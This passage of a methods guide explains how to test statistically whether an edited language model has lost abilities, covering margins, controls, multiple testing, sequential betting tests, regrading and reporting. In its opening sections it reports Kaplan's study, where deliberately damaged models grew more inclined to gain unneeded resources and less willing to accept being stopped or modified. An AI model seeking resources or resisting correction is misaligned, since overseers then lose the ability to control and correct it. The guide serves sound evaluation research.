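*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used both controls to measure changes in a model's dispositions, or stable behavioral tendencies. It tested whether models declined chances to gain resources they didn't need ("self-interest"), whether they accepted being stopped or modified, and whether they refused harmful requests. It used 30 questions for each of the first two tendencies, with six wordings per question, and 35 harmful requests for the third. Another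 language model classified the replies.

For the rerun control, 40 versions of the models answered everything twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for two versions on self-interest, one on accepting modification and none on harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two such intervals in 40.

To create the damaged models, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared them with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, to avoid attributing the effects of fine-tuning itself to the harmful content. This mattered because fine-tuning Llama on correct advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

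Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
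| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the test could detect a shift of about three points with 80% power. Thirty questions were enough because each produced 12 answers and few answers changed, since the model gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time. The planning formula gives a similar result for 360 pairs of answers with a flip rate of 5% and little correlation within groups. With reasoning off, and for Llama, answers varied more, and the smallest shift the test could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points.

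At a harmful share of 75%, Kaplan could show that the model was within three points of the comparison model with reasoning on, the more precise of the two setups, but the same model had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. A model that passes a test under one setting may therefore have changed under another. If people will use the edited model both with and without reasoning, the researcher has to test both.

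Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers. That is as large as the margin in the running example, so the researcher should run the baseline and the edited model on the same server.

The study is an imperfect template because Kaplan tested only two small models and calculated the bounds on undetected changes after the experiments, without fixing a margin in advance. But its controls make the results much easier to interpret than before-and-after scores alone.

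### Tuning on the test questions

A good design becomes unreliable if the researcher keeps adjusting the edit until it passes. Suppose five versions each have a true loss of exactly three points, and so a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 23%.

Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Cost of Language* how much this kind of choice can change a result. They studied centroid erasure, which sorts a model's internal representations of words into clusters and replaces each representation with the average of its cluster. The strength of the replacement is adjustable. They then used the weakened model's predictions to adjust the original model's, hoping to make the original rely more on images.

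Using the same modification strength for all six visual tasks raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Choosing the best strength for each task from its own test results increased the average gain to 5.4 points, but also hid losses on two tasks. Accuracy on judging depth fell by 2.4 points at the shared strength but rose by 1.6 at the best one, and a 2.1-point loss on judging spatial relations became zero.

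Across seven models, choosing the strength from a task's own results gave an average gain of 3.9 points, while choosing it from the other five tasks gave 0.9. Paruchuri and colleagues label the higher figures an upper limit and use the common strength for their main significance tests.

Kaplan handled a similar problem by writing new questions. A preliminary run covered seven dispositions, and the main study kept the ones that had changed most. Self-interest worsened by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 points on the new questions. Some shrinkage was likely because Kaplan had chosen that disposition for its large change. The researcher can likewise tune the edit on the pilot questions, then test the final version once on new ones.

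### Testing many abilities

Paruchuri and colleagues' results also show that a combined result can be significant when none of its parts is. At the common strength, the intervention corrected 75 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers and turned 50 right answers wrong. McNemar's test on these totals gives a two-sided p-value of 0.025. But testing the six tasks separately gives six chances of a false alarm, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. No task met the resulting threshold of 0.83%.

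The tasks were small, with 117 to 143 questions each. They averaged about 21 flips, and at least 17 of 21 would have to go in the same direction for a change to be significant after the correction. The results support an average gain over this set of questions but don't show which tasks improved. Large effects could still be significant, as when Qwen3-VL-4B lost 20.5 points on one task.

Holm's method controls false alarms as well as Bonferroni and is slightly less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values for the edited model's five areas and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Each area has 300 questions, but because they are grouped, they carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. At a flip rate of 12%, the researcher can reliably detect a loss of about nine points in a single area, which is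 enough to rule out the largest losses that a three-point average loss might hide.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks would have been significant if tested alone, but were not after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had only overall scores and so could not run a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

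A claim that every area lost less than three points needs no correction for multiple testing. All five non-inferiority tests must pass, so an edit that causes too large a loss in even one area still has only a 5% chance of passing them all. But requiring all five to pass reduces power. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each test, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,500 independent questions in each area, or 7,500 altogether.

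### Stopping early

A researcher might check the results after every 300 questions and stop as soon as the edit passes. If the researcher runs an ordinary test at each of five checks, an edit with a true loss of exactly three points would pass about 13% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to plan the five checks in advance and use a 1% significance level for each.

A sequential test lets the researcher check for a loss after every question. One version works like a series of bets. The researcher starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each lost item and halves it for each gained item. If the edit did no overall harm, losses and gains are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The researcher can stop and report a loss as soon as the stake reaches 20. In exchange for being able to stop early,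 the researcher needs more evidence. With no gains, this test needs eight lost items, while the exact paired test needs five.

To show that the loss is smaller than three points, the researcher can multiply the stake after each independent question by

1 + 0.25 × (0.03 − D),

where D is 1 for a lost item, −1 for a gained item and 0 for an unchanged one. If the true loss is three points or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, so reaching 20 is evidence that the loss is smaller. For a harmless edit with a flip rate of 12%, this test passes by about question 600 half of the time, but reaching an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,200 questions. The fixed test needs 825. When questions come in groups, the researcher should place one bet per group, using the average of D. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) similarly bets on independent blocks of results instead of the related results inside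 them.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to build confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. They save the most questions when models differ clearly. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied such methods to public results and found that half of MMLU's questions settled only 50% of the orderings among 20 top models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also notes that models with similar performance may need almost the full set. An edited model usually performs very similarly to its baseline, so the researcher should budget for the full test and not rely on stopping early.

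### Changing the grading afterwards

Researchers sometimes discover that a grading rule is wrong after they have seen the results. A researcher who sees the edited model fail an item may look for a reason to accept its answer without checking whether the baseline deserves the same leniency. Correcting only the edited model's failures makes the edit look safer than it is.

*Steering Under Compression* shows how to correct a scoring rule fairly. After changing their rule for reading GSM8K answers, the researchers applied the new rule to all 45 sets of stored answers from their tests of tone steering, across every model and condition. They compared every answer whose grade changed with the correct answer, and checked that no answer previously marked right was now marked wrong. They also published a dated list of this and other departures from their original plan.

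The researcher testing the edited model can save every answer in full so that a reader can compare the results under both grading rules.

### With only ten questions

A researcher who can write only ten questions should make them unrelated, cover the abilities most at risk and ask for written answers. It is worth asking each question many times at normal temperature, or recording the probability of the correct token for single-token answers, because neither requires writing more questions.

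The researcher should average the repeated answers to each question. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 scenarios, averages its 30 runs of each scenario. Counting the runs separately would have given 6,750 observations and standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Publishing the test items that the model stopped or started passing after the edit lets other people test those abilities further. The researcher can reasonably claim that the edit didn't cause gross breakage, such as empty replies or a collapse in accuracy, but not that it preserved the model's abilities.

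### What to report

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard and applies it to a comparison of two compressed models. The usual report would give only their scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. The fuller report adds that 17.7% of the items flipped, and that the test had 1,000 items when a two-point margin required 2,730. Combining Singh's standard with Kaplan's controls, a report on the edited model should include:

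- the margin, and the date when the researcher fixed it
- the numbers of lost and gained items, and the accuracy drop with its confidence interval
- the numbers of questions and groups, next to the number that the margin required
- the results of the rerun control and the damaged-model control
- the temperature, reasoning setting, server and grading rule, with any changes to the plan
- every comparison the researcher ran, with the questions and both models' full answers

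An honest report of the weak result from the original ten questions would be: "The edited model lost one item, a question about a capital city, and gained none. This is compatible with no loss of ability or with an accuracy drop of up to 39 points."

For the full design, an adequate result might read: "On 1,500 new questions in 300 groups, the edited model missed 95 that the baseline answered correctly and correctly answered 85 that the baseline missed, an accuracy drop of 0.7 points. The 95% upper bound on the drop, accounting for the groups, is 2.6 points, which is below the three-point margin we set in advance."
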